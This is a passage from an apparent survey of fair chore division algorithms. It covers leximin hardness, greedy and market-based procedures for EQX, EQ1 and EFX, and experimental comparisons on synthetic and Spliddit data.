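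Weighting the sums t₁ to tₙ is less extreme. If five agents each distribute 1,000 points over the chores, no sum exceeds 5,000, so weights of 5,001⁴, 5,001³, 5,001², 5,001 and 1 reproduce leximin with a linear objective. But the largest weight is about 6 × 10¹⁴, and multiplying it by a cost of 200 gives an 18-digit number, so solving five programmes with small numbers is safer.

### Where the time goes

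There are about 95 trillion ways to divide twenty chores among five agents. A solver skips most of them, but it has to prove that none of the skipped divisions is better. It has to do this in up to five successive steps, any of which can be hard.

The proof is slow when the highest cost in the best fractional solution is far below the true minimum. In the flat with the drains, the fractional solution has a highest cost of only 4, because Anna, Ben and Carla share the drains, while the true minimum is 10. The solver can confirm this only after it has tried giving the drains to each of the three, and an instance with many heavy chores needs many such trials.

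Ties add to the computation. Of the 27 ways to divide the flat's three chores, ten have a highest cost of 10. The first step can return any of these, so the second step may have to replace that allocation with another.

Symmetry between agents enlarges the search. If five agents have identical costs, permuting five different bundles among them gives 120 allocations with the same sorted costs, and a solver that does not detect this symmetry may have to rule out each one separately. Requiring agent 1 to bear at least as much as agent 2, agent 2 at least as much as agent 3, and so on removes most of these copies, but is safe only when the agents are interchangeable. Identical chores also create copies, which a solver can avoid by recording how many of those chores each agent does instead of which ones.

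The number of extra variables and constraints grows with n², which also slows the solver down when there are many agents. *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization* (Śliwiński, 2024) presents two approximation schemes that reduce the size of the problem. They are faster but don't guarantee an exact answer.

### Costs of 0 or 1

When every chore costs each person either 0 or 1, leximin needs no solver. Freeman and colleagues give a two-step algorithm:

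1. Give each chore that costs somebody 0 to one of the people it costs nothing.
2. Hand out the remaining chores, which cost everybody 1, in turn.

They state that the result is Pareto optimal, EFX, EQX and DEQX. It is also a leximin allocation. If u chores remain for the second step, every allocation has a total cost of at least u. This one has a total of exactly u, and no two people's costs differ by more than 1. Suppose another allocation were leximin-better. At the first position where the sorted lists differ, its entry would be lower. Its later entries could be no higher than that one, so they could not exceed the corresponding entries in the balanced list. Its total would then be below u, which is impossible.

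If seven chores remain for three people, for example, their costs are 3, 2 and 2, whoever does the free chores.

*Almost Group Envy-free Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Chores* (2019) uses a similar procedure in a setting that includes goods. The procedure gives each chore to the agent with the highest normalised utility so far, and the paper proves by induction that the partial allocation is leximin at every step.

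Leximin is easy here, but Freeman and colleagues prove that a closely related problem with costs of 0 or 1 is NP-complete, namely deciding whether any Pareto optimal allocation satisfies strict EQX, which also covers zero-cost chores. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some k points in a network touch all its links. They turn each point into an agent and each link into a chore that costs 0 only to the agents at its two ends. For a network with r points, they add r − k chores that cost every agent 1.

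There are fewer of these costly chores than agents, so at least one agent has a cost of 0. Under strict EQX, nobody can then do two costly chores, or a costly chore and a free one, because dropping the free one would still leave a cost of 1. The costly chores therefore go to r − k agents, and the other k must do all the link chores, which is possible only if their points touch every link. Under leximin, it does not matter who does the free chores, so this difficulty does not arise. The strict requirement is also easy to meet without Pareto optimality, since Hosseini and colleagues find an allocation that is both strictly EFX and strictly EQX in polynomial time.

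### When extra chores become harder

Leximin can be easy to compute even when costs are not additive. Suppose a flatmate can fit in two errands after work without losing sleep, but each further errand takes an hour of her sleep. Her costs, measured in hours of lost sleep, are binary supermodular, meaning that each extra chore adds either 0 or 1 and never adds less when she already has more to do.

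*Fair Chore Division under Binary Supermodular Costs* (Barman, 2023) proves that a Lorenz-dominating allocation always exists for such costs and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one. With costs, an allocation is Lorenz-dominating if it minimises all the sums t₁, t₂, …, tₙ at once. Leximin minimises them in order, starting with t₁, so a Lorenz-dominating allocation is always leximin. With other kinds of costs, such an allocation may not exist. Suppose there are two agents and two chores, S and T, and each chore has a cost of 10 for agent 1 and 11 for agent 2. Giving each agent one chore minimises the highest cost, t₁, at 11, but giving both chores to agent 1 minimises the total, t₂, at 20.

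Barman also gives polynomial-time algorithms for allocations that are EF1 and Pareto optimal, and for ones that are Pareto optimal and give every agent her maximin share (MMS). An agent's maximin share is the lowest cost she could achieve for the costliest bundle, judged by her own costs, if she divided all the chores into n bundles. These results are separate because a Lorenz-dominating allocation can fail EF1 and can give an agent a cost above her maximin share. In some instances, no Pareto optimal allocation is even approximately EFX, however loose the approximation.

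### Two levels of cost

Asking people only whether each chore is easy or difficult makes fairness properties easier to achieve but does not make leximin easy to compute. In *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* (2021), Ebadian, Peters and Shah let an easy chore cost 1 and a difficult one cost p > 1, and people may disagree about which chores are difficult. They find an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation in polynomial time with a market-based algorithm. If each person i has her own whole number pᵢ, they can give everyone her maximin share. *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations* (2026) extends the maximin-share result to any pᵢ > 1. The allocations in these results need not be leximin.

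Computing leximin is NP-hard even when every cost is 1 or 3. The proof uses a variant of the three-dimensional matching construction, with one agent for each allowed triple and one chore for each element of the three sets. A chore costs an agent 1 if the element is in her triple and 3 otherwise. If there are g triples and a perfect matching needs q of them, the construction also includes g − q chores that cost every agent 3.

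Suppose no agent may bear a cost above 3. An agent who does one of the added chores can then do nothing else, which leaves q agents for the 3q element chores. None of them can do more than three chores, so each must do exactly three that cost her 1, and these are the elements of her own triple. The smallest achievable maximum cost is therefore 3 exactly when a perfect matching exists. Each agent's costs for all the chores add up to the same total, so normalising the costs does not make the problem easier.

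The line between easy and hard cases of leximin is known more precisely when an item can be a chore for one person and a good for another. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) shows that a leximin allocation can be computed in polynomial time if every item is worth either −1 or some fixed positive whole number to each agent. If the two values are instead −p and q, where p and q are coprime and p is at least 3, the problem is NP-hard.

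### One common cost, or none

With restricted additive costs, each chore has a base cost, and each agent's cost for doing it is either that base cost or zero. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Allocating Chores with Restricted Additive Costs*, give the example of assigning papers to reviewers. A long paper takes more effort than a short one, but a reviewer who asked for a paper does not mind reading it.

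For leximin, the free chores are again easy to assign, because giving each one to an agent who has zero cost for it raises nobody's cost. The agents all agree on the cost of each remaining chore. Dividing these chores is still NP-hard, since Partition is the special case with two agents and no free chores. But the agents are now interchangeable, so a solver can order them by cost and avoid most of the symmetry.

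For these costs, a leximin allocation also gives everyone her maximin share. Its highest cost is the lowest that any division of the remaining chores can achieve, and an agent who divides all the chores herself must include those, so she cannot achieve a lower one. Leximin also satisfies EFX, EQX and Pareto optimality in this case, and the four guarantees together are unusually strong.

The guarantees depend on removing only chores with positive cost. Lin and colleagues use the strict version of EFX, which can conflict with Pareto optimality. Their algorithm first divides the chores that have positive cost for every agent into n bundles. The agents then take turns adding chores that have zero cost for them to the bundles they like best, and the algorithm matches agents to bundles only at the end. The allocation is strictly EFX, gives every agent her maximin share and has at most twice the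 lowest possible total cost. No algorithm that guarantees strict EFX can improve on the factor of 2. A polynomial-time version keeps strict EFX but lets an agent's cost reach 4/3 of her maximin share.

Hosseini and colleagues credit Sun and Chen (2025) with a randomised method for the same costs. Every allocation it can produce is EF1, EQ1 and Pareto optimal. Everyone has the same expected cost, and no group can gain in expectation by misreporting its costs.

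None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm for leximin. But some groups may want only Pareto optimality and the versions of EFX and EQX that remove only chores with nonzero disutility. They can assign the zero-disutility chores first, then assign the rest from largest disutility to smallest, giving each to whoever has the least total disutility so far.

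## Greedy and market-based alternatives

A simple greedy rule gives the heaviest remaining chore to whoever has done least so far. When people disagree about which chore is heaviest, there are two ways to follow this rule. The first picks the person, then gives her the remaining chore she finds heaviest. The second picks the chore, then gives it to the person whose total would be lowest after receiving it. Freeman and colleagues prove that the first method always produces an EQX allocation and the second a DEQ1 allocation, both in polynomial time. Neither method guarantees Pareto optimality, so they also give a slower algorithm that uses prices to achieve both Pareto optimality and EQ1.

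### The least burdened agent takes her worst chore

At each step of the first procedure, the agent with the lowest cost so far takes the remaining chore that costs her most. Chores P, Q and R have costs of 1, 10 and 10 for agent 1, and 17, 2 and 2 for agent 2, so the procedure runs like this:

| Step | Who picks | Chore taken | Costs to agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 (both are at 0) | Q | 10 and 0 |
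| 2 | Agent 2 | P | 10 and 17 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | R | 20 and 17 |

If agent 2 picks first, the result is the same.

The proof of EQX looks at the last chore that an agent i picks. Call it y. Her picks never get heavier, because each one is the heaviest chore left by her own costs, so y is the lightest chore in her bundle. Just before she took y, nobody had a lower cost than she did, and nobody's cost has fallen since. Therefore, for every chore x in her bundle and every other agent k,

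cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{y}) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ).

This is EQX, even in the strict version that also removes zero-cost chores.

The costs of 20 and 17 are far worse for both agents than leximin's 1 and 4. No other allocation of P, Q and R is EQX, so any procedure that guarantees EQX would produce the same costs. But this procedure can also choose a worse allocation when a better EQX one exists. If two chores have costs of 1 and 5 for agent 1, and 5 and 1 for agent 2, each agent takes the chore that costs her 5. Swapping the chores would give both agents a cost of 1, and that allocation is also EQX.

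Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, show that EQX can force a high total cost, whatever procedure is used. In the smallest case of their construction, three chores might cost agent 1 97, 1 and 2, and agent 2 1, 97 and 2. In every EQX allocation, each agent does the chore that costs her 97 and one of them also does the third chore, for a total of 196. The lowest possible total is 4. The construction extends to any number of agents, n. If each agent's costs add up to 1, the total under every EQX allocation can be close to n, the total if every agent did all the chores, while the lowest possible total is close to 0.

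Choosing the best EQX allocation does not avoid this and is also computationally hard. Li and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an EQX allocation whose total cost is less than n above the lowest possible for an EQX allocation. For a fixed number of agents, *Equitable Allocation for Mixtures of Goods and Chores* (Hosseini and Sethia, 2025) gives a pseudo-polynomial dynamic programme that finds the EQX allocation minimising either the total cost or the highest cost to any one agent.

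EQ1 is much easier to achieve. In the proof above, each agent picks her worst remaining chore only to ensure that her last pick is her lightest. For EQ1, it is enough that she can drop her last pick, whatever its size, so the least burdened agent can take the remaining chore she minds least. With P, Q and R, agent 1 takes P and agent 2 takes Q. Agent 1 must then take R, because her cost so far is 1 and agent 2's is 2. The final costs are 11 and 2, and the allocation is Pareto optimal.

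That is partly luck. Suppose four chores have these costs:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 45 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 45 |

If agent 1 starts, she takes the first chore, agent 2 takes the second and third, and agent 1 takes the fourth. Their disutilities are 23 and 25, but exchanging bundles would reduce them to 22 and 20.

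Li and colleagues prove that some EQ1 allocation always has a total cost no higher than one agent's cost for all the chores, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can find such an allocation. They prove the same for EF1. Allocations that meet this bound can still be wasteful. With three or more agents and costs scaled to total 1, even approximating the lowest total cost of an EQ1 allocation to within 1/2 is NP-hard.

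### Each chore goes where it leaves the lowest total

The second procedure takes the chores in any fixed order and gives each one to the agent whose total cost, including that chore, would be lowest. For P, the totals would be 1 for agent 1 and 17 for agent 2, so agent 1 gets it. For Q they would be 11 and 2, and for R 11 and 4, so agent 2 gets both. This is the leximin allocation, and for these three chores every order leads to it.

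The proof of DEQ1 again looks at the last chore that agent i receives, y. She got it because nobody else would have had a lower total with it. Agent k's cost has not fallen since then, so at the end

cᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ cₖ(Aₖ) + cₖ(y).

Giving k a copy of y is therefore enough to bring her cost up to i's, which is what DEQ1 requires.

This procedure also guarantees that the highest cost to any agent is at most n times the highest cost under leximin. Each chore raises the highest cost so far by at most the lowest cost that any agent has for that chore, because the agent with that lowest cost could have taken it. The final highest cost is therefore at most the sum of these lowest costs. No allocation has a lower total cost than that sum, so the sum is at most leximin's total, which is at most n times leximin's highest cost. The first procedure has no such limit, even for two agents.

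The inequality covers only the last chore each agent receives, so DEQX can fail. Freeman and colleagues' four-chore instance shows how:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If the chores are assigned in the order shown and the tie for c₁ goes to agent 1, agent 2 gets c₂ and agent 3 gets c₃ and c₄, with costs of 1, 2 and 5. Agent 2 could take a copy of c₃ and still bear only 4, less than agent 3's 5. Moving c₃ to agent 2 produces the leximin allocation, with costs of 1, 4 and 2. Assigning the chores in reverse order would have produced this allocation directly.

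The allocation can also fail to be Pareto optimal. Suppose three chores, taken in order, have costs of 6, 4 and 7 for agent 1, and 7, 9 and 1 for agent 2. Agent 1 gets the first chore because 6 is less than 7. Agent 2 gets the second because her total would be 9 and agent 1's would be 10, and she also gets the third. Their totals are 6 and 10, but exchanging the first two chores would reduce them to 4 and 8. The procedure cannot make that exchange because it never reassigns a chore.

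### Prices that rule out waste

The market-based algorithm prevents waste by giving each chore x a positive price p(x), which acts as notional pay for doing it. For each agent i, the ratio cᵢ(x)/p(x) is the chore's cost to her per unit of pay. Let αᵢ be her lowest ratio over all the chores. The chores with this ratio are her best-paid chores, and throughout, the algorithm assigns her only these.

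Any allocation that meets this condition is fractionally Pareto optimal (fPO), so no reallocation improves on it, even one that splits chores. To see why, assume that all costs are positive, since a chore that costs somebody nothing can simply go to her. Let A meet the condition, and suppose that an allocation B, possibly with split chores, leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Write p(S) for the total price of the chores, or parts of chores, in S. Every chore costs agent i at least αᵢ per unit of pay, and the chores she does under A cost her exactly that, so

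αᵢ · p(Bᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Bᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(Aᵢ) = αᵢ · p(Aᵢ).

Dividing by αᵢ shows that nobody earns more under B than under A, and that anyone who is better off under B earns strictly less. Total pay is then lower under B than under A, which is impossible because both allocations assign all the chores at the same prices.

This is a version of the first welfare theorem of economics. Conversely, every fPO allocation has prices that satisfy the condition. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* uses the same condition in another form to find EF1 allocations, giving each agent i a weight of 1/αᵢ.

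### The market algorithm

The algorithm of Freeman and colleagues has three phases.

1. **Start from the lowest total cost.** Give each chore to an agent who has the lowest cost for it, and set its price equal to that cost. Every agent then does chores with a ratio of 1, and no chore has a lower ratio for anyone.

2. **Move chores towards the least burdened agent.** If the allocation is not EQ1, take the agent with the lowest cost and look for a chore that is among her best-paid ones but belongs to somebody else. If its owner would still bear more than the lowest cost after giving it up, move it. Otherwise, look at the best-paid chores of the owners found so far, then at those of their owners, and so on. A chore can pass along such a chain one agent at a time. It is always among the best-paid chores of both the giver and the receiver, so the condition still holds.

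3. **Lower prices.** If no such move is available, take all the chores that belong to the least burdened agent and to the agents linked to her by these chains. Lower their prices by the same factor until some other chore becomes one of the best-paid for one of these agents. Then return to phase 2.

The price cuts don't break the condition either. For agents inside the linked group, the ratios of the group's chores all rise together. Agents outside the group do none of these chores, and the lower prices make the chores less attractive to them.

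With P, Q and R, the algorithm needs one price cut and one move:

| Stage | Prices of P, Q, R | Agent 1's ratios | Agent 2's ratios | Costs to agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 5, 5 | 17, 1, 1 | 1 and 4 |
| After the price cut | 0.2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 85, 1, 1 | 1 and 4 |
| After moving Q | 0.2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 85, 1, 1 | 11 and 2 |

After phase 1, agent 1 bears 1, while agent 2 would bear 2 even without one of her chores, so EQ1 fails. Agent 1's only best-paid chore is P, which she already does. The algorithm therefore cuts P's price from 1 to 0.2, so that it pays agent 1 no better than Q and R. Q can then move to agent 1. Without Q, she would bear 1, which is less than the 2 that agent 2 now bears, so the allocation is EQ1 and the algorithm stops.

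The allocation after phase 1 was leximin, but the algorithm moved away from it to satisfy EQ1. The same thing happens in the four-chore instance. In the run that Freeman and colleagues describe, agent 2 starts with c₁, c₂ and c₃. Moving c₁ to agent 1 produces the leximin costs of 1, 4 and 2, which fail EQ1. The algorithm then cuts the price of c₁ from 1 to 0.4 and moves c₂ to agent 1 as well, for final costs of 6, 2 and 2.

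### Why it stops, and how long it takes

The lowest cost in the group never falls, because a chore leaves an agent only if she would still bear more than that cost. No new agents violate EQ1 between price cuts. Agents who still violate EQ1 at a price cut are outside the linked group, so their chores keep their original prices. These fixed prices limit how far other prices can fall, because once the linked group's chores pay little enough, one of the violators' chores becomes attractive and can move.

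There could still be a very long series of tiny price cuts. To prevent that, Freeman and colleagues round every cost up to a power of 1 + ε before starting. Each price cut then raises some agent's lowest ratio by a factor of at least 1 + ε. After some preprocessing, every agent's lowest ratio starts at 1, and if the costs are whole numbers, then before the last cut it cannot exceed the largest cost. With five agents, costs of up to 1,000 and ε = 0.01, there are at most about 3,500 price cuts.

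Rounding makes the result approximate. After an agent drops some chore, her cost is at most 1 + 3ε times any other agent's, and no other allocation lowers everyone's cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, these margins are 3% and 1%. The running time is polynomial in m, n, 1/ε and the number of digits in the largest cost.

If the costs are whole numbers, a small enough ε makes both guarantees exact, because the approximation errors become too small to matter. Freeman and colleagues prove that 1/(6m·c³) is small enough, where c is the largest cost of a single chore. For twenty chores with costs of up to 100, that means an ε of about 1 in 120 million. The exact version therefore runs in pseudo-polynomial time, polynomial in m, n and c. Unlike the bound for the leximin dynamic programme, this bound holds for any number of agents.

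The algorithm avoids leximin's hardness because it can check whether an allocation is finished using only local information. Efficiency can be verified from the prices by computing one ratio for each agent and chore, and EQ1 by comparing each agent with the least burdened one. Leximin has no comparable shortcut, because confirming that an allocation with unequal costs is optimal can require solving Partition, even for two identical agents.

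### Sorting is enough for two agents

With two agents, a list of the chores in increasing order of c₁(x)/c₂(x) can replace the price cuts. The chores that agent 1 minds least, relative to agent 2, come first. Agent 1 takes chores from the front of the list and agent 2 does the rest. The allocation is fPO wherever the list is split, because under suitable weights each chore goes to an agent with the lowest weighted disutility for it.

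An EQ1 allocation can be found by moving the cut along the list until agent 1's cost first reaches or passes agent 2's. Let x be the chore at which this happens, u agent 1's cost for the chores before x, and v agent 2's cost for the chores after it. Agent 1 takes x if u ≤ v, and otherwise agent 2 does. Whoever takes x bears at least as much cost as the other agent, but would bear no more than the other without x. With P, Q and R, x is Q. Since u = 1 and v = 2, agent 1 takes Q, and the costs are 11 and 2, as in the market algorithm.

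The same list gives an allocation that is EF1 and fPO. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* credits Aziz and colleagues with a two-agent algorithm for EF1 and Pareto optimality, based on the older Adjusted Winner method. In the version here, both u and v use agent 1's costs, and x is the first chore at which u + c₁(x) ≥ v. Agent 1 takes x if u ≤ v, and agent 2 takes it otherwise. Agent 1 then either has no envy or loses it by dropping x. The same holds for agent 2 because the chores at the front of the list are relatively worse for her, so if the front part costs agent 1 at least as much as the back part, it does for agent 2 too.

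The allocation this EF1 method produces depends on which agent's costs it uses. For P, Q and R, using agent 1's costs leaves the agents with costs of 11 and 2. Starting from the other end with agent 2's costs leaves them with 1 and 4, the leximin allocation. Both allocations are EF1, but most people would prefer the second.

### Leximin allocations that no prices support

A leximin allocation is always Pareto optimal, but it need not be fPO. Suppose three chores have these costs:

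| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 8 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Leximin gives the first chore to agent 1 and the other two to agent 2, so each has a cost of 10. If agent 1 gave agent 2 half of the first chore in exchange for 0.6 of the second, her cost would be 5 + 4.8 = 9.8 and agent 2's would be 5 + 3.6 + 1 = 9.6. Both would be better off, so the allocation is not fPO.

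The problem is that no prices support this division. Agent 1 will choose the first chore over the second only if it pays at least 10/8 = 1.25 times as much, but agent 2 will choose the second over the first only if the first pays at most 10/9, or about 1.11, times as much. Unequal totals do not cause the problem. Adding a fourth chore with disutility 0 for agent 1 and 98 for agent 2 makes both totals 118, and leximin still divides the first three chores in the same way.

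The market algorithm cannot return this leximin allocation. It instead gives the second chore to agent 1 and the other two to agent 2, for costs of 8 and 11. The total is 1 lower than under leximin, but the burdens are less equal. If the chores are indivisible, leximin's failure to satisfy fPO does no harm, because the agents cannot make the trade that would improve on its allocation. If the chores recur every week, the agents can make the trade over time. Over ten weeks, for example, agent 1 could do the first chore five times and the second six times.

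### EF1 and efficiency for more agents

Replacing EQ1 with EF1 in the market algorithm is difficult. EQ1 compares agents' costs, which a price cut does not change. Market algorithms for EF1 usually compare the total prices of bundles, so a price cut also changes which agents count as overloaded. For goods, price increases and transfers move a single measure of progress in one direction, which proves that the algorithm terminates. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* explains that for chores, price changes and transfers can have conflicting effects on that measure.

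That paper proves that an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation always exists. The proof avoids the problem by using a fixed-point argument, which does not by itself give a fast way to find the allocation. However, the paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of agents.

A count of the possible fPO allocations shows why a fixed number of agents helps. In an fPO allocation, each chore goes to the agent with the lowest weighted cost for it. For each pair of agents and each chore, the space of weights has one boundary where the two agents' weighted costs are equal. With three agents and twenty chores, there are 60 boundaries, which are lines that divide a plane into at most 1,831 regions. Each region corresponds to one allocation, so apart from ties at the boundaries, at most 1,831 of the roughly 3.5 billion possible allocations are fPO. This advantage disappears quickly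 as the number of agents grows. With ten agents and twenty chores, the same count allows up to about 10²¹ regions, more than the 10²⁰ possible allocations.

Murhekar (2026) writes in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* that it is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation for groups of any size.

### Coming within a constant factor of EFX

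Some instances with four or more agents have no EFX allocation, so an algorithm for larger groups can promise only an approximation. An allocation is λ-EFX if, for all agents i and k and every chore x in i's bundle,

cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ λ · cᵢ(Aₖ).

When λ = 1, λ-EFX is the same as EFX. For any ε between 0 and 1, Murhekar gives an algorithm that finds a (3 + ε)-EFX allocation in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. Qin and colleagues independently obtained the same guarantee. The best earlier polynomial-time result for general additive costs, by Zhou and Wu in 2024, had a factor that grew with n². Garg, Murhekar and Qin had shown in 2025 that a 4-EFX allocation always exists, and Garg and Murhekar had improved this to 2-EFX in 2026, but neither proof gave a polynomial-time algorithm for large groups.

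The new algorithm also uses prices, and starts by letting agents share chores. Every agent must earn 1 unit of pay from her best-paid chores, but no chore may pay more than a fixed cap in total. When a chore's price exceeds the cap, the agents do only part of it. The cap stops one heavy chore from providing an agent's whole income.

For example, suppose two agents with identical costs have one chore that costs 12 and four that cost 2. Without a cap, the heavy chore would have a price of 1.2, which is more than one agent is supposed to earn, and each light chore would have a price of 0.2. With a cap of 1/2, the price of the heavy chore rises to 2.25 and the agents do only two-ninths of it. Each light chore then pays 0.375, and total pay is still 2.

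Finding such prices was the main obstacle to a fast algorithm. Murhekar finds approximate prices by adjusting how much each chore pays out. For fixed payouts, a standard minimum-cost flow computation determines how much each agent earns from each chore and produces matching prices. The algorithm uses those prices to set the next payouts, and repeats until every agent earns close to 1.

The algorithm then rounds the shared chores to whole ones and repairs the result with swaps. An agent with a heavy chore can exchange it for the bundle she finds least burdensome, while keeping her other chores. The other agent ends up with only the heavy chore, so she cannot have an EFX complaint, because dropping it would leave her with nothing. The earlier method used a fixed price to decide which chores were heavy enough to swap, and could not get below a factor of 4. Letting that threshold depend on the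 rounded allocation lowers the factor to 3, and the approximate prices add the ε.

If earnings from each chore are capped at 1/2, agents can earn n units in total only if there are at least 2n chores. For smaller instances, Murhekar credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact EFX allocation whenever there are at most 2n chores.

A factor of 3 is a loose guarantee, since an agent's chores may still cost her 30 after she drops the lightest one, while another agent's bundle would cost her only 10. But leximin guarantees no factor at all when there are three or more agents. In the instance with ten errands and an extra chore, one agent does all ten errands and another does nothing. The idle agent's bundle costs 0, so the allocation is not λ-EFX for any λ. Leximin does guarantee Pareto optimality, which the (3 + ε)-EFX theorem does not.

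### Two questions from 2020

Freeman and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an allocation that is both EQ1 and Pareto optimal when the costs are large numbers. Sorting answers this for two agents, and there has been partial progress for larger groups. *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2022) notes that its techniques also work for chores. They find an EQ1 and fPO allocation in pseudo-polynomial time, and in polynomial time if each agent uses only a fixed number of different costs. For example, if every agent rates the chores on five levels of difficulty, the running time stays polynomial however large the costs are. The general question appears to remain open.

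The greedy procedure guarantees only DEQ1. An obvious next step is to keep moving single chores until no DEQX violation remains. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour study this process in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, using the game of jobs choosing machines, whose equilibria are the DEQX allocations when all costs are positive. They prove that the process always ends, whatever the order of moves, but their general upper bounds on the number of moves are exponential. One is the number of possible allocations, and another, for whole-number costs, grows as 4 to the power of the total load.

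These are upper limits, so they don't show that the process is slow in practice. Even when all agents have identical costs, the number of moves can depend heavily on their order. The process ends after at most m moves if each step gives the heaviest chore that can usefully move to the agent with the lowest total, but it can take exponentially many moves if the lightest goes first.

No polynomial-time algorithm for DEQX with general additive costs seems to have appeared since 2020, nor has a proof that the problem is hard. Requiring Pareto optimality as well adds a difficulty, because the market algorithm checks for violations involving the least burdened agent, but a DEQ1 or DEQX violation may involve only other agents.

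## What the experiments found

Leximin can fail EQ1, EQX, EF1 and EFX, but the proofs do not show how often it does. The main evidence comes from Freeman and colleagues, who ran four procedures on 3,613 instances: leximin, the greedy rule that gives the least burdened agent her worst remaining chore, the market-based algorithm for EQ1 and Pareto optimality, and a lottery used by the fair-division website Spliddit. Leximin had the best overall record and took the longest to run.

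### Random costs

The 1,000 synthetic instances each have five agents and twenty chores. For each agent, Freeman and colleagues drew twenty random shares that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter 10 (higher values make the shares more equal). They multiplied the shares by 1,000 and rounded them up to whole numbers to get the costs. They then lowered randomly chosen costs by 1 until each agent's total was 1,000, so the costs are normalised.

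With these settings, no agent finds any chore vastly better or worse than the others. The average cost is 50, and about two-thirds of the costs lie between 35 and 65. A cost below 15 occurs about once in 900 draws, and one above 100 about once in 200. Instances like the one where an errand costs one agent 1 and another 1,000 practically never occur.

### Costs from Spliddit users

The other 2,613 instances came from users of Spliddit, a free website that computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2014. The site added chores in April 2015, after requests that came mostly from health care workers who needed to divide shifts, according to *Carnegie Mellon Project Divides Everyday Tasks, Expenses* (Spice, 2015).

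Spliddit inferred users' costs from comparisons between chores. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, describe an interface that showed a baseline chore next to each of the others. The user picked the chore she preferred and entered how many times she would do it to avoid doing the other one once. For example, she might wash the dishes three times to avoid mowing the lawn once. Users could also list several copies of a chore. The site then scaled each person's answers so that her costs for all copies of all the chores added up to 100.

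Suppose two flatmates must cook seven times a week, wash up seven times, and empty the bins and dust once each. The first minds cooking twice as much as any other task, so her cost is 8.70 for each meal and 4.35 for each other task. The second minds all sixteen tasks equally, at 6.25 each. The market algorithm's guarantee holds only for whole-number costs, so Freeman and colleagues rounded every cost up. This changes the first flatmate's costs to 9 and 5 and the second's to 7. Their totals become 108 and 112, so the costs are no longer normalised.

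Rounding distorts the costs more when there are many chores. With 400 chores, the average cost before rounding is only 0.25, so most costs round up to 1 and the agents look nearly identical. Leximin is always EQX and EFX for identical agents, so some of its successes on the Spliddit data may come from the rounding. Freeman and colleagues removed instances with more than 1,000 copies of any chore because rounding typically made them trivial. They also removed instances with fewer chores than agents, where giving each agent at most one chore satisfies EQX. This left 2,613 of the 2,889 instances, with 2 to 15 agents and 3 to 1,100 distinct chores.

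### Spliddit's lottery

Spliddit's own procedure first lets people share chores. A linear programme finds the fractions that give everyone the same cost and keep it as low as possible. A second programme turns these fractions into probabilities for allocations of whole chores, and the site draws one allocation at random. Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, says everyone equally dislikes her bundle, but only the expected costs are equal.

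In one instance, agent 1 has costs of 10 and 90 for chores x and y, and agent 2 has costs of 99 and 1. The first programme gives agent 2 all of y and about a twelfth of x, so each agent's cost is about 9.2. In about eleven draws out of twelve, the lottery gives x to agent 1 and y to agent 2, for costs of 10 and 1. In the remaining draw, agent 2 does both chores at a cost of 100 and agent 1 does nothing. That outcome fails EQ1 because agent 2 would still have a cost of 1 after dropping x.

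The lottery makes more sense for chores that recur. Ariel Procaccia, who led the project, told Spice that inequalities tend to balance out when a group repeats the lottery every week. Over 52 weeks, each agent in the example can expect to bear a burden of about 477. Leximin would give the same allocation every week, so one agent would bear 520 over the year and the other 52. The lottery spreads the burden equally, but it raises the total from 572 to about 954.

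For two agents with normalised costs, Hosseini and colleagues construct a lottery in which expected costs are equal, neither agent is envious in expectation and every outcome is EF1. They divide the chores into two bundles so that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets which, then assign the bundles by a coin toss. With x and y, each agent always gets one chore and has an expected cost of 50. No lottery with equal expected costs and only EF1 outcomes can give lower expected costs in this example, because an agent who did both chores would still be envious after dropping one. Guaranteeing EF1 in every outcome therefore makes both agents' expected costs more than five times as high as under Spliddit's lottery.

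### Results for the four procedures

| Procedure | Satisfied on every instance | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | DEQX and PO | EQX and EFX on more than 80% of instances in both datasets |
| Greedy | EQX | Never PO on the synthetic data |
| Market | EQ1 and PO | Also DEQ1 and EF1, but EQX and DEQX less often |
| Spliddit's lottery | Equal expected costs before the draw | Worse than leximin and the market algorithm on both datasets |

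Only the last column comes from the experiments, because the entries in the middle column follow from theorems or from the design of the procedures. Freeman and colleagues averaged the lottery's results over 100 runs.

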